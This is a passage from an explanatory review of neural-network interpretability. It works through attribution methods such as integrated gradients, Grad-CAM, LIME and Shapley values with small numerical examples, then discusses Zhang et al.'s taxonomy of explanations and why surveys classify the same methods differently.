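The difference comes from where each network subtracts the 1. The first subtracts it after combining the inputs, so the last ReLU has an average slope of 1/2, which halves both contributions. The second subtracts it from x₁ alone, which multiplies only x₁'s contribution by 2/3. Gradients don't have this problem because a function's slope at a point is the same however a network computes the function. Average slopes can depend on how the network computes it once several inputs feed into one neuron.

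Integrated gradients combines the invariance of gradients with the use of a baseline:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x′ is the baseline, and α moves the input along a straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the actual input (α = 1). The method averages each feature's gradient along this line and multiplies the average by the feature's change from its baseline value.

In the example, the line passes through the points (α, 0.5α), where the evidence adds up to 1.5α. Both gradients are 1 until the sum reaches the cap at α = 2/3, and zero afterwards. Each gradient therefore averages 2/3 along the line, and the attribution is (2/3 × 1, 2/3 × 0.5), or (2/3, 1/3).

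The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) because the gradients account for every small change in the output along the line. This property, called completeness, guarantees sensitivity because if x and x′ differ in only one feature, that feature's score must equal the whole change in the output.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. With ten points, six fall below the cap, which gives (0.6, 0.3) and a total of 0.9 instead of 1. With a hundred points, the total is 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise users to check the total. The method only needs repeated gradient calculations, so it requires no special rules for different layer types.

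Any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives a method that satisfies both axioms, so integrated gradients is not the only one that does. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal credit to two features with the same values and interchangeable roles. They acknowledge that averaging over several paths can also do this.

### Grad-CAM

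In deep networks, gradients can vary between nearby inputs almost like white noise, so maps that score every pixel are often hard to read. Grad-CAM scores regions of an image instead. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid showing how strongly the filter responded at each position.

Grad-CAM first computes a weight for each feature map, then adds up the weighted maps:

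αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Lᵢⱼ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏᵢⱼ)

Here f_c is the network's score for class c, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the response of filter k at position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions. The weight αₖ is the average gradient over the whole feature map. ReLU removes negative values, so the result shows only the regions that support the class. The program then enlarges this coarse grid to the size of the image.

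Grad-CAM needs the activations and gradients of one convolutional layer. Users generally choose the last one, which *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) describes as the expected best compromise between meaning and location. An earlier method, class activation mapping, produced similar pictures but worked only on networks with a particular kind of final layers, a restriction that Grad-CAM removed.

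The running example has no convolutional layer, but x₁ and x₂ could be the two positions of a single feature map, with f as the rest of the network. Both gradients are zero at (1, 0.5), so the feature map's weight is zero and Grad-CAM's heatmap is blank. Grad-CAM has no baseline and, like the plain gradient, can suffer from saturation.

Averaging the gradients can also hide a position that contributed to the score. Suppose the class score is the response at the first of two positions minus the response at the second, and the responses are 1 and 0. The first position produces the whole score, but the gradients are 1 and −1, so they average to zero and the map is blank. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that avoids this by multiplying each response by its own gradient.

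### LIME and Shapley values

Two model-agnostic methods also produce local attributions. Both can switch features on and off and record the model's outputs. In the example, "on" means the feature's actual value and "off" means its baseline value.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| on | off | 1 |
| off | on | 0.5 |
| on | on | 1 |

LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

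Σ_z π(z) × [f(x_z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where z records which features are on, x_z is the corresponding altered copy of the input, π(z) is the weight of that copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The simple model is usually linear, and its coefficients are the attribution. With equal weights and no penalty, the best fit to the four copies is

g(z) = 0.125 + 0.75z₁ + 0.25z₂

so the attribution is (0.75, 0.25). The fit is wrong by 0.125 on every copy, including the original.

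LIME normally gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. As the weight of the copy with both features off falls towards zero, the attribution approaches (0.5, 0). Removing one feature at a time and measuring the drop in the output also gives (0.5, 0). If the copies differ only slightly from the original, the evidence never falls below the cap and LIME gives (0, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues therefore warn that LIME doesn't guarantee sensitivity.

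Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. The value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where d is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that excludes i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are on. The second bracket is the effect of switching on feature i after the features in S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before it.

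Two features can be added in two orders. If x₁ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ comes first, it adds 0.5 and x₁ adds the other 0.5. The average contributions are 0.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

This matches the equally weighted LIME fit only because there are two features. For the product of three features that are all 1, with a baseline of 0, each Shapley value is 1/3, but each coefficient of the equally weighted fit is 1/4. KernelSHAP chooses the weights in LIME's formula so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values for any number of features.

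Shapley values satisfy implementation invariance, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes, because they depend only on outputs. However, they require a lot of computation, because each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) states that computing them exactly is NP-hard in general, meaning no efficient method is known. KernelSHAP therefore tests only a sample of the combinations.

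### Why the methods disagree

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient; gradient times input | 0 | 0 | response to a tiny change at the input |
| LRP, positive-weights rule | 0 or 0.67 | 0 or 0.33 | shares of the output passed back through one particular network |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale); integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 | change from the baseline as both features rise together |
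| Shapley values; equally weighted LIME | 0.75 | 0.25 | average effect of switching each feature on |
| Removing one feature at a time | 0.5 | 0 | effect of switching each feature off alone |

Nothing about the function is hidden here, so the disagreement can't come from missing information about the model. The methods measure different things.

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) describes both integrated gradients and Shapley values as following paths from a reference point to the input. Integrated gradients moves all features at once, while Shapley values move them one at a time, in every order. In the example, moving one feature at a time favours x₁ because x₁ can reach the cap alone.

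There may be no correct choice between them. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Shrikumar and colleagues regard an all-or-nothing answer here as a failure, but Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference "somewhat subjective". Someone who wants to know which input is holding the output down needs the integrated gradients answer, while the Shapley answer suits someone who wants to know which inputs the output requires.

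The disagreement is also large in practice. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 means that both explanations rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

Disagreement between methods with different assumptions can reflect the model as well as those assumptions. If f were linear with no bias, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and Shapley values would all agree for a baseline of zero, so when they disagree, the model must be non-linear between the baseline and the input. Sarpong and Commey therefore go slightly too far in concluding that such disagreement reflects only the methods' assumptions and not the model.

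### How the baseline changes the answer

A single method can also give different results when the baseline changes. In the running example, integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0) with a baseline of (0, 0.5), because x₂ never changes. With a baseline of (1, 0) it gives (0, 0), because the output is already 1 there.

In the bank's flagged payment, the card is abroad and the phone is at home, and the explanation depends on which payment it is compared with. If the comparison is an ordinary payment at home, only the card's location differs, so integrated gradients gives the card all the credit. If it is an ordinary holiday payment, with both abroad, only the phone's location differs, so the phone gets all the credit. Both answers are right, but each explains only why the network flagged this payment rather than the one it was compared with.

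Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For images of handwritten digits, they chose an all-black image as a baseline because it matches the background. For DNA, they used the average frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output is near zero, such as a black image for object recognition.

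With a black baseline, integrated gradients always gives black pixels a score of zero, even if the object in the picture is black, because it multiplies each score by xᵢ − xᵢ′. Averaging over many baselines from the training data reduces the dependence on any one of them. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing the baseline from zero to the average input could reverse the sign of most features' scores. They don't regard this as a fault in the method, as long as researchers report which baseline they used.

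### What attributions can establish

Attributions can help people decide what to investigate. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether molecules are active against a target, and found that several atoms in one molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours. They traced this to a flaw in the network's architecture that made it treat those atoms alike. The attribution was useful because they could check the architecture independently.

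An attribution doesn't show how the output would change if a feature changed. The functions min(x₁ + x₂, 1) and ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ both output 1 at (1, 0.5), and integrated gradients gives both the attributions (2/3, 1/3). But setting x₂ to zero lowers the linear function's output to 2/3 and leaves the output of min(x₁ + x₂, 1) unchanged. Someone who wants to know the effect of removing x₂ should remove it and run the model again.

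Correlated features cause further difficulties. Suppose x₂ is always half of x₁ in the data. Switching off one feature then creates inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0), and the model's output there may be meaningless. One alternative is to define v(S) as the average output over realistic inputs that match the known features. But knowing either feature now reveals the other, so they share the credit equally. A feature that the model ignores can therefore receive credit if it is correlated with one that the model uses.

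Someone who wants to know whether COMPAS uses race would have to check how the software that computes Shapley values defines a missing feature before relying on those values. Sarpong and Commey also warn that most attributions are not causal effects in the world without further assumptions about how the data arose.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking of them by overall importance to a model can be faithful, stable and complete at once, whichever attribution method produces it. A faithful ranking matches how the model uses the features, a stable one stays the same when the model is retrained, and a complete one puts every pair of features in order.

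If x₂ is always half of x₁ in the running example, then min(x₁ + x₂, 1), min(1.5x₁, 1) and min(3x₂, 1) have the same output on all the data, and training could produce any of them. Integrated gradients gives the attributions (2/3, 1/3), (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively, each faithful to its own model. A method that gives the same result for all three models must either rank the two features wrongly for at least one model or leave them unranked.

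Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. In their example, a lender's model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Retraining the model on the same data with a different random seed can change which of the two appears as the main reason for refusing credit.

They address this by training at least 25 models and averaging the Shapley-based scores, which reduced reversals to below 1%. Features that the data cannot separate are then tied. This is a sensible way to study which features matter in general. But a lender that uses only one of those models still has to explain that model's decisions, and the average may not describe them.

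## How does Zhang et al.'s survey classify explanations of neural networks?

Zhang and colleagues make Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability more precise. They say an explanation should ideally be a set of if-then rules, or something people can turn into rules, with terms that come from knowledge of the field. An image classifier takes pixels as input, for example, but people describe pictures by their colours, materials, textures and objects. A network for DNA sequences takes single letters as input, while biologists look for motifs, which are short recurring patterns.

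This survey is easy to confuse with Zhang and Zhu's 2018 survey, *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, which covers only convolutional networks.

Zhang and colleagues' definition is broad enough to count the source code of Linux and a very deep decision tree as interpretable, although the code might overwhelm a developer. They don't require a model to be simulatable in Lipton's sense. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) do aim for simulatability in *Beyond Sparsity*, because a doctor who can step through a prediction can check each step against medical knowledge.

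Each standard suits a different user. A programmer looking for a bug in Linux can look up what any line does without keeping the rest of the code in mind, but a doctor choosing a treatment doesn't have time to work this way.

### Three dimensions

The first dimension separates passive methods from active ones. Passive methods explain a network after it has been trained. Active methods change the network's architecture or training to make it more interpretable, often by adding a penalty to the training loss.

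The second dimension is the type of explanation. There are four types, which Zhang and colleagues list in order of increasing explanatory power:

- examples, which are similar or typical inputs
- attribution, such as a saliency map
- hidden semantics, which is what a hidden neuron or layer represents
- rules, including decision trees.

The third dimension ranges from local to semi-local to global explanations. A semi-local explanation covers a group of similar inputs. Anchors, for instance, finds a rule for which the network nearly always makes the same prediction on inputs that satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues also count integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP as semi-local, because these methods explain an input relative to a reference point.

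Zhang et al. distinguish model-agnostic methods from others only to subdivide rule extraction and attribution. They do not treat the distinction as a separate dimension.

The type of explanation is the least common of the three dimensions, and Søgaard considers this kind of dimension redundant or inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues separate explanations, such as saliency maps, from ways of producing them, such as sensitivity analysis. Guidotti and colleagues had a similar list, but it mixed the two.

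Zhang et al. order explanations by how much the reader has to add. A rule such as "Flag the payment if card and phone are in different countries" is complete as it stands. A saliency map leaves the reason implicit, and an example leaves even more to the reader, who has to guess how it resembles the case being explained.

### Rules: the KT algorithm

Fu (1991) introduced the KT algorithm, a decompositional method, in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* and tested it on a network that detected wind shear from infrared sensors.

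Suppose the bank has a single neuron that flags payments:

y = σ(4x₁ + 3x₂ − 3x₃ − 2)

Here x₁ is 1 if the payment comes from a new device, x₂ is 1 if the amount is unusually large, and x₃ is 1 if the customer has confirmed the payment. The algorithm treats the neuron as on when y is above a threshold, here 0.8.

It first separates the inputs with positive weights, x₁ and x₂, from the input with a negative weight, x₃. It then looks for combinations of x₁ and x₂ that can switch the neuron on by themselves. For each combination, it checks whether x₃ has to be absent.

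| Inputs equal to 1 | Total | Output y | Above 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0.88 | yes |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.73 | no |
| x₁, x₂ | 5 | 0.99 | yes |
| x₁, x₃ | −1 | 0.27 | no |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 2 | 0.88 | yes |

A new device is enough to switch the neuron on, but only if the customer hasn't confirmed the payment. This gives the first rule, "x₁ and not x₃". A new device and a large amount together are enough even if the customer has confirmed the payment, which gives the second rule, "x₁ and x₂". The two rules cover every input for which y is above 0.8.

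The rules depend on the threshold. A large payment from a known device gives 0.73, which is neither clearly on nor clearly off. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm would add a third rule, "x₂ and not x₃".

The algorithm uses the signs of the weights to narrow its search for rules. An input with a positive weight can only help switch the neuron on, so a rule for "on" either requires that input or ignores it. If the weight is negative, the rule either forbids the input or ignores it. For n inputs, this cuts the number of possible rules from 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ, which is about a million when n is twenty. The number still doubles with each extra input, so the algorithm also limits how many conditions a rule can have, and so it may miss some rules.

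### Are rules still the best explanation when there are hundreds of them?

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) applied this kind of search to two problems from molecular biology. They capped the number of rules the search could find, but it still returned about 300 for each problem, and matching the networks more closely would have required many more.

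They thought that people could cope with 300 rules, since some expert systems written by hand had more. Their complaint was that such lists hide the structure of the network. In one example, a neuron gives equal positive weights to B, C and D and an equally large negative weight to E. The search produces four separate rules, which all follow from a single statement:

if 3 of {B, C, D, not E} are true, then A

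Their own algorithm searches for rules in this form. It groups similar weights, replaces each weight with its group's average, drops the groups that make no difference, and retrains the biases. The number of ordinary if-then rules that one such rule can replace grows quickly with the number of conditions. For example, "any 5 of these 10" replaces 252 if-then rules.

Both versions are rules that describe the same behaviour, but a person would learn far more from the short one. The ordering by explanatory power therefore ranks explanations by how explicit they are, not by how much people understand from them. A few good examples could easily teach someone more than 252 rules. Zhang and colleagues partly concede this when they warn that rules are not useful in practice unless somebody controls their complexity.

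A long list of rules is less of a problem when explaining a single decision, because only the rules that apply to that case matter. Zhang and colleagues observe that newer rule methods have moved toward explaining single decisions. Most global rule extraction dates from when networks and data sets were small, and they think it unlikely that one decision tree could faithfully imitate a deep network. One of the local methods they describe looks for the smallest set of features whose presence is enough for the prediction, and for features that would change the prediction if they were added. Its explanations take the form "because these features are present and those are absent".

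### Hidden semantics: what does a neuron respond to?

Activation maximisation looks for the input that activates a chosen neuron most strongly:

x* = argmax [act(x) − λΩ(x)]

where act(x) is the neuron's activation, Ω(x) is a penalty for unnatural images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Trying every image is impossible, since even black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels number about 10²³⁶. A program instead starts from some image and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that increases the expression in brackets.

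Without the penalty, there may be no best image. Suppose a neuron takes only two pixels as input and computes 4x₁ − 2x₂, where negative values stand for dark pixels. Making the first pixel brighter always raises the activation, so no image maximizes it. With the penalty x₁² + x₂² and λ = 1, the best image is (2, −1), which correctly shows that the neuron responds to a bright first pixel and a dark second one.

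On real networks this kind of penalty still leaves a lot of noise, so researchers also penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Adding (x₁ − x₂)² to the penalty changes the best image in the example to (1, 0). The picture is smoother, but it no longer shows that the neuron responds to darkness in the second pixel. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) make the general objection that the result combines what the network computes with a preference the researcher added, and they question how far anyone can trust it.

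Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) took a different approach in *Network Dissection*. Instead of generating an image, they compared each unit's activity with images in which people had already labelled the pixels. A unit here is one filter of a convolutional network. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and marked the regions above that level. They then measured how well these regions matched each of 1,197 concepts, such as lamps, wood or the colour red:

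IoU = (pixels in both the region and the concept) / (pixels in either)

The name stands for "intersection over union". Suppose that across the whole data set a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000, and 200 are in both. The score is 200 / (1,000 + 3,000 − 200), or 0.053. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04, so this unit counts as a lamp detector even though 80% of the pixels it marks don't show lamps.

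*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that even the best units Bau and colleagues show reach only about 0.3. Scores are low partly because of how the score is designed. If lamps cover 5% of the pixels and a unit marks 0.5%, all of them on lamps, it scores 0.1. Bau and colleagues also report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not which networks have more.

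To check the labels, they showed people the 15 images that most activated each unit and asked whether a phrase described the marked patches. For the units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer, 71% of the automatic labels passed, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, only 37% passed, compared with 82%. The labelled data set had few words for the simple patterns that early layers respond to.

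Another experiment tested whether single units are the right thing to label. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures of them. This loses no information, because a later layer can undo the mixing and keep the network's predictions the same. But the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. In that network, training had lined up concepts with individual units far more often than chance would. However, Zhang and colleagues cite later work by Fong and Vedaldi, who found that representing one concept usually takes several filters together.

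More seriously, the 2023 critique points out that a high overlap doesn't show that the network uses the unit as a lamp detector. To find out, someone would have to remove the unit and see whether the network gets worse at tasks that depend on recognizing lamps.

### Global attribution: testing a concept

Attribution to pixels is hard to extend from one image to a whole class, because the same pixel can show an ear in one photograph and grass in another. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that attributes predictions to concepts instead of pixels.

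Kim and colleagues represent stripes by running photographs of striped things and random photographs through the network, then training a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations in one hidden layer. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the side with the striped photographs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes a simpler version, which subtracts the average activations of the random photographs from the average for the striped ones.

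If the layer has two neurons, and the averages are (0.9, 1.0) for striped photographs and (0.3, 0.2) for random ones, then v is (0.6, 0.8). The next step is to measure how fast the zebra score h rises when the activations of a zebra photograph x move a little in this direction:

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

where ∇h(x) is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations.

| Zebra photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity to stripes, S |
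|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| B | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.1 |
| C | (−1, −0.5) | −1.0 |
| D | (2, 1) | 2.0 |

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive S, here 0.75. Zhang and colleagues describe the score as an average sensitivity, but Kim and colleagues count only the signs, so B contributes as much as D.

This makes the score unstable when sensitivities are close to zero. If a different set of random photographs had turned v by about 13 degrees, to (0.4, 0.92), B would have become slightly negative and the score would have dropped to 0.5. *α-TCAV* (2026) identifies this all-or-nothing count as a source of large variance.

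Even a meaningless set of photographs produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and discard the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes the test as comparing the concept's scores with those of vectors that separate one random set from another, which usually average close to 0.5. The test removed some misleading results, including one that made dots seem important for recognizing zebras in one layer of an image network.

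TCAV can check guesses from other methods. Activation maximisation had produced a picture of a dumbbell with an arm attached, which suggested that the network had learned arms as part of the object. Kim and colleagues tested this using 30 photographs for each of several concepts, and found that arms mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts did.

Kim and colleagues also built a test with a known answer. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different shares of wrong captions. Removing the captions showed how much each network had depended on them. The networks relied mostly on the picture to recognise cabs, but for cucumbers their reliance on it varied. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns. Fifty people looked at saliency maps for two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption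 was more important. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Kim and colleagues did not ask people to use TCAV scores, so this is more evidence against the saliency maps than evidence that people understand TCAV.

They applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. For mild cases, TCAV gave a high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The network did often grade mild cases as moderate, and the doctor they consulted said she would want it to give the aneurysms less weight in mild cases.

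The researcher has to think of the concept first. Someone who never suspected the captions would not have tested them.

### Examples: which training cases led to this prediction?

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, explain a prediction by finding the training examples that most affected it. The direct way would be to remove one example, retrain the model, and see what changes. Doing this for every example takes far too long, so they estimate the result from the model that already exists:

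change in test loss from removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The loss L measures how wrong the model is on an example, and n is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how strongly the removed example z was pulling on the model's parameters. H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the average training loss curves. The more sharply it curves, the more the remaining data constrain the parameters, and the less they shift when z is removed. The gradient ∇L(z_test) converts this shift into a change in the loss on the case being explained. An example was helpful if removing it would increase that loss.

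A very small model shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the model predicts the same number θ for everything, its loss is ½(θ − z)², and the training examples are 1, 2 and 6. Training gives θ = 3, the average. The example 6 has a gradient of −3 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing it will change θ by −1. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives θ = 1.5, a change of −1.5. The estimate is a third too small because the removed example is a third of the data. With a thousand examples, it would be only 0.1% too small.

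The mathematics assumes that training has found the single best set of parameters, which is rarely true of neural networks. Koh and Liang tested the method on a small convolutional network that had not finished training, and the predicted changes still had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual ones.

Their most convincing example uses a simpler model, which predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. Of the 24 children in the data, three had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the others, leaving four children, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Reading the model's weights didn't reveal the cause, because 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the feature for being a child. But when Koh and Liang computed influences for one of the misclassified children, each of the four remaining children was 30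 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential of the roughly 20,000 patients.

This kind of explanation helps the people who maintain a model find data they can correct. It is less useful to a patient, who would learn which earlier cases mattered but not why. This is consistent with Zhang et al.'s ordering, which ranks examples low.

### Active methods: training a network to be interpretable

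Wu and colleagues, who include Doshi-Velez, train a network so that a small decision tree can imitate it. Training minimises

Σ loss + λΩ(W)

where W stands for the network's weights and λ sets the importance of the penalty Ω. To compute the penalty, a program fits a decision tree to the network's own predictions and counts how many questions the tree asks on average. If half the patients need one question, a quarter need two and a quarter need three, the penalty is 1.75. Wu and colleagues chose this average because it is the number of steps a person would take to work out a typical prediction.

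Fitting a tree doesn't produce a gradient that the training algorithm could use to adjust the weights and shorten the tree's average path. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, smaller network to estimate the average path length from the first network's weights, and this estimate has a gradient.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on speech recordings and on data from patients with sepsis and HIV. When the trees had to be small, the networks predicted better than networks trained with the usual penalties on large weights, and usually better than decision trees trained directly on the data. A sepsis specialist found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure, which led to ideas about what was missing from the data. Wu and colleagues describe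 their models as easier for people to simulate, but they measured this by path length and did not test it with a group of users.

The tree agreed with the network in only 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the task, so Rudin's objection to surrogates still applies. Trepan's trees agreed with their networks in 86% to 96% of cases on other tasks, although those networks hadn't been trained to be simple. An active method can therefore produce an explanation that is no more faithful than a passive method's. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes active methods as producing the prediction and the explanation together, which isn't true of tree regularisation.

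Li and colleagues built a network with a prototype layer to classify handwritten digits. The network compresses each image from 784 pixels to 40 numbers, and the prototype layer measures the squared distance from the compressed image to each of 15 prototypes, which are also lists of 40 numbers. The prediction depends only on these distances. In the simplest version, each class has one prototype, and the network predicts the class whose prototype is nearest. With two classes, an image at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for "3" and 4 from the prototype for "8" gets a probability of 95% for "3".

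Training minimises a sum of four terms:

- the classification error
- the error in reconstructing an image from its 40 numbers
- the average distance from each prototype to the nearest training image
- the average distance from each training image to the nearest prototype.

The second term produces a decoder that can draw any prototype as a picture. The third keeps the prototypes close to real images, so that the pictures look like digits. The fourth spreads the prototypes out so that every training image has one nearby. The network classified 99.22% of test images correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, so this result is weak evidence of how much accuracy the method would lose on harder problems. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) extended the idea to photographs in *This Looks Like That*, using prototypes for parts of an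 object instead of whole images.

Zhang and colleagues order explanations by how explicit they are, not by how faithful they are to the network. They put the extracted trees at the top and prototypes at the bottom, because prototypes are examples. But the prototypes take part in every prediction, while the trees only approximate the network.

Active methods also exist for the two middle types, hidden semantics and attribution. For hidden semantics, Zhang and Zhu describe a method that adds a penalty for each filter in a high layer. The penalty pushes the filter to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as an animal's head, and to stay inactive otherwise. The method doesn't require labeled parts. For attribution, Zhang and colleagues review a method that trains a network so that its local attributions are accurate and stable.

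### The gaps in the map

Two kinds of engagement, four types of explanation and three ranges give 24 combinations. Zhang and colleagues arrange the methods they reviewed in a table with one cell for each combination. The version below lists one or two methods per cell.

| | Local | Semi-local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, rules | features present and absent | Anchors | KT, Trepan |
| Passive, hidden semantics | none | none | activation maximisation, Network Dissection |
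| Passive, attribution | LIME, gradients | integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | TCAV |
| Passive, examples | influence functions | none | none |
| Active, rules | none | regional tree regularisation | tree regularisation |
| Active, hidden semantics | none | none | one concept per filter |
| Active, attribution | training for stable attributions | none | joint training with a feature selector |
| Active, examples | none | none | prototype layers |

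Ten cells contain no explicit method. Zhang and colleagues present such gaps as suggestions for future research, but the gaps have different causes.

Four of the empty cells are in the rows for hidden semantics, and they are empty largely because of how that category is defined. Zhang and colleagues say that an explanation of what a neuron represents is global by nature, so the local and semi-local cells could hardly contain anything. They also note that many local attribution methods could be applied to a hidden neuron instead of the output. This would show which pixels activated the neuron in one image, and would fill the passive local cell.

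The table has two more gaps, for active local examples and active local rules, because it lists most methods in only one place. It lists prototype networks and trees only as global, though they can also explain single predictions. For instance, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a prototype network that labels one bird a clay-colored sparrow because of its head and wing bars. Wu and colleagues suggested a local version of tree regularisation as future work, but the path one patient takes through their tree is already a local rule.

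Later work has filled the cell for passive global examples. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) expresses the final layer of a trained image classifier in terms of prototypical parts, without retraining the network. This shows which features the classifier generally uses to recognize a class, such as Scott's oriole. In *EPIC*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) also use prototypes to explain pretrained classifiers. They tested their method on ImageNet, which is much larger than the sets of bird and car photographs that researchers normally use for prototype networks. *ProDG* (2026) calls the combination of post-hoc methods and prototypes an active area of research.

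That cell may never have been empty. Zhang and colleagues mention a general method for choosing representative examples, but they left it out because this part of the survey covers only deep networks. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) lists two post-hoc methods, from 2019 and 2020, as both local and global. Both methods are based on influential training examples.

The three remaining gaps are all semi-local: passive examples, active examples and active attribution. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) estimate the effect of removing a group of training examples. Koh and Liang had left this problem open, since their formula works only when the model changes very little. The 2019 method still explains a single prediction, so it doesn't fill the gap for passive examples, where a semi-local explanation would have to cover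 a group of predictions.

*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) describes a semi-local active method. When no single small decision tree imitates a network well, the method divides the inputs into regions that people can recognise and trains the network to resemble a small tree in each region. A doctor could then read only the tree for one kind of patient.

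Zhang et al. also concluded that active methods as a whole were underexplored, though they saw more and more work on them. By 2025 the field was large enough for *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, which covers networks that produce explanations along with their predictions. Researchers still use Zhang et al.'s terms. For example, *PhiNet* (2026), which describes an interpretable network for recognising speakers by voice, classifies earlier work as passive or active and as local or global.

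## Why do surveys classify the same method differently?

Zhang and colleagues call integrated gradients semi-local, while Søgaard calls it local. Disagreements like this are common, and two reviews examined them. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compared eleven papers published between 2019 and 2021. *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2022) looked for faults in ten taxonomies and proposed a replacement. Most of the conflicts they found arise because authors ask different questions about a method, but some are mistakes.

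### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Speith found that nearly all the papers classified methods as post-hoc or built-in, local or global, and model-agnostic or model-specific. Beyond these three axes, the papers built their categories in four different ways.

| Basis of the taxonomy | Typical categories | Whom it suits, according to Speith |
|---|---|---|
| how a method works | altering inputs, using the model's structure, combining other explanations | people who develop new methods |
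| what a method produces | feature importance, surrogate models, examples | people choosing a method for an application |
| separate conceptual dimensions | the three axes, plus extras such as output format | people who want an overview of the field |
| a mixture of these | surrogate models, feature relevance, visual explanations, local explanations | newcomers |

A classification that uses separate dimensions is easy to extend, but one list that Speith cites has more than 30 dimensions, which is too many for an overview.

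The mixed taxonomies have a worse problem. They list four categories as if each method belonged to only one, but LIME fits all four. Some also wrongly exclude local and visual explanations from the model-specific methods, even though gradient saliency is model-specific and produces both. Speith recommends mixed taxonomies to newcomers because they cover so many methods, although newcomers are the readers least likely to notice these errors. He also says that readers should treat these taxonomies with caution.

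### Conflicting labels for the same method

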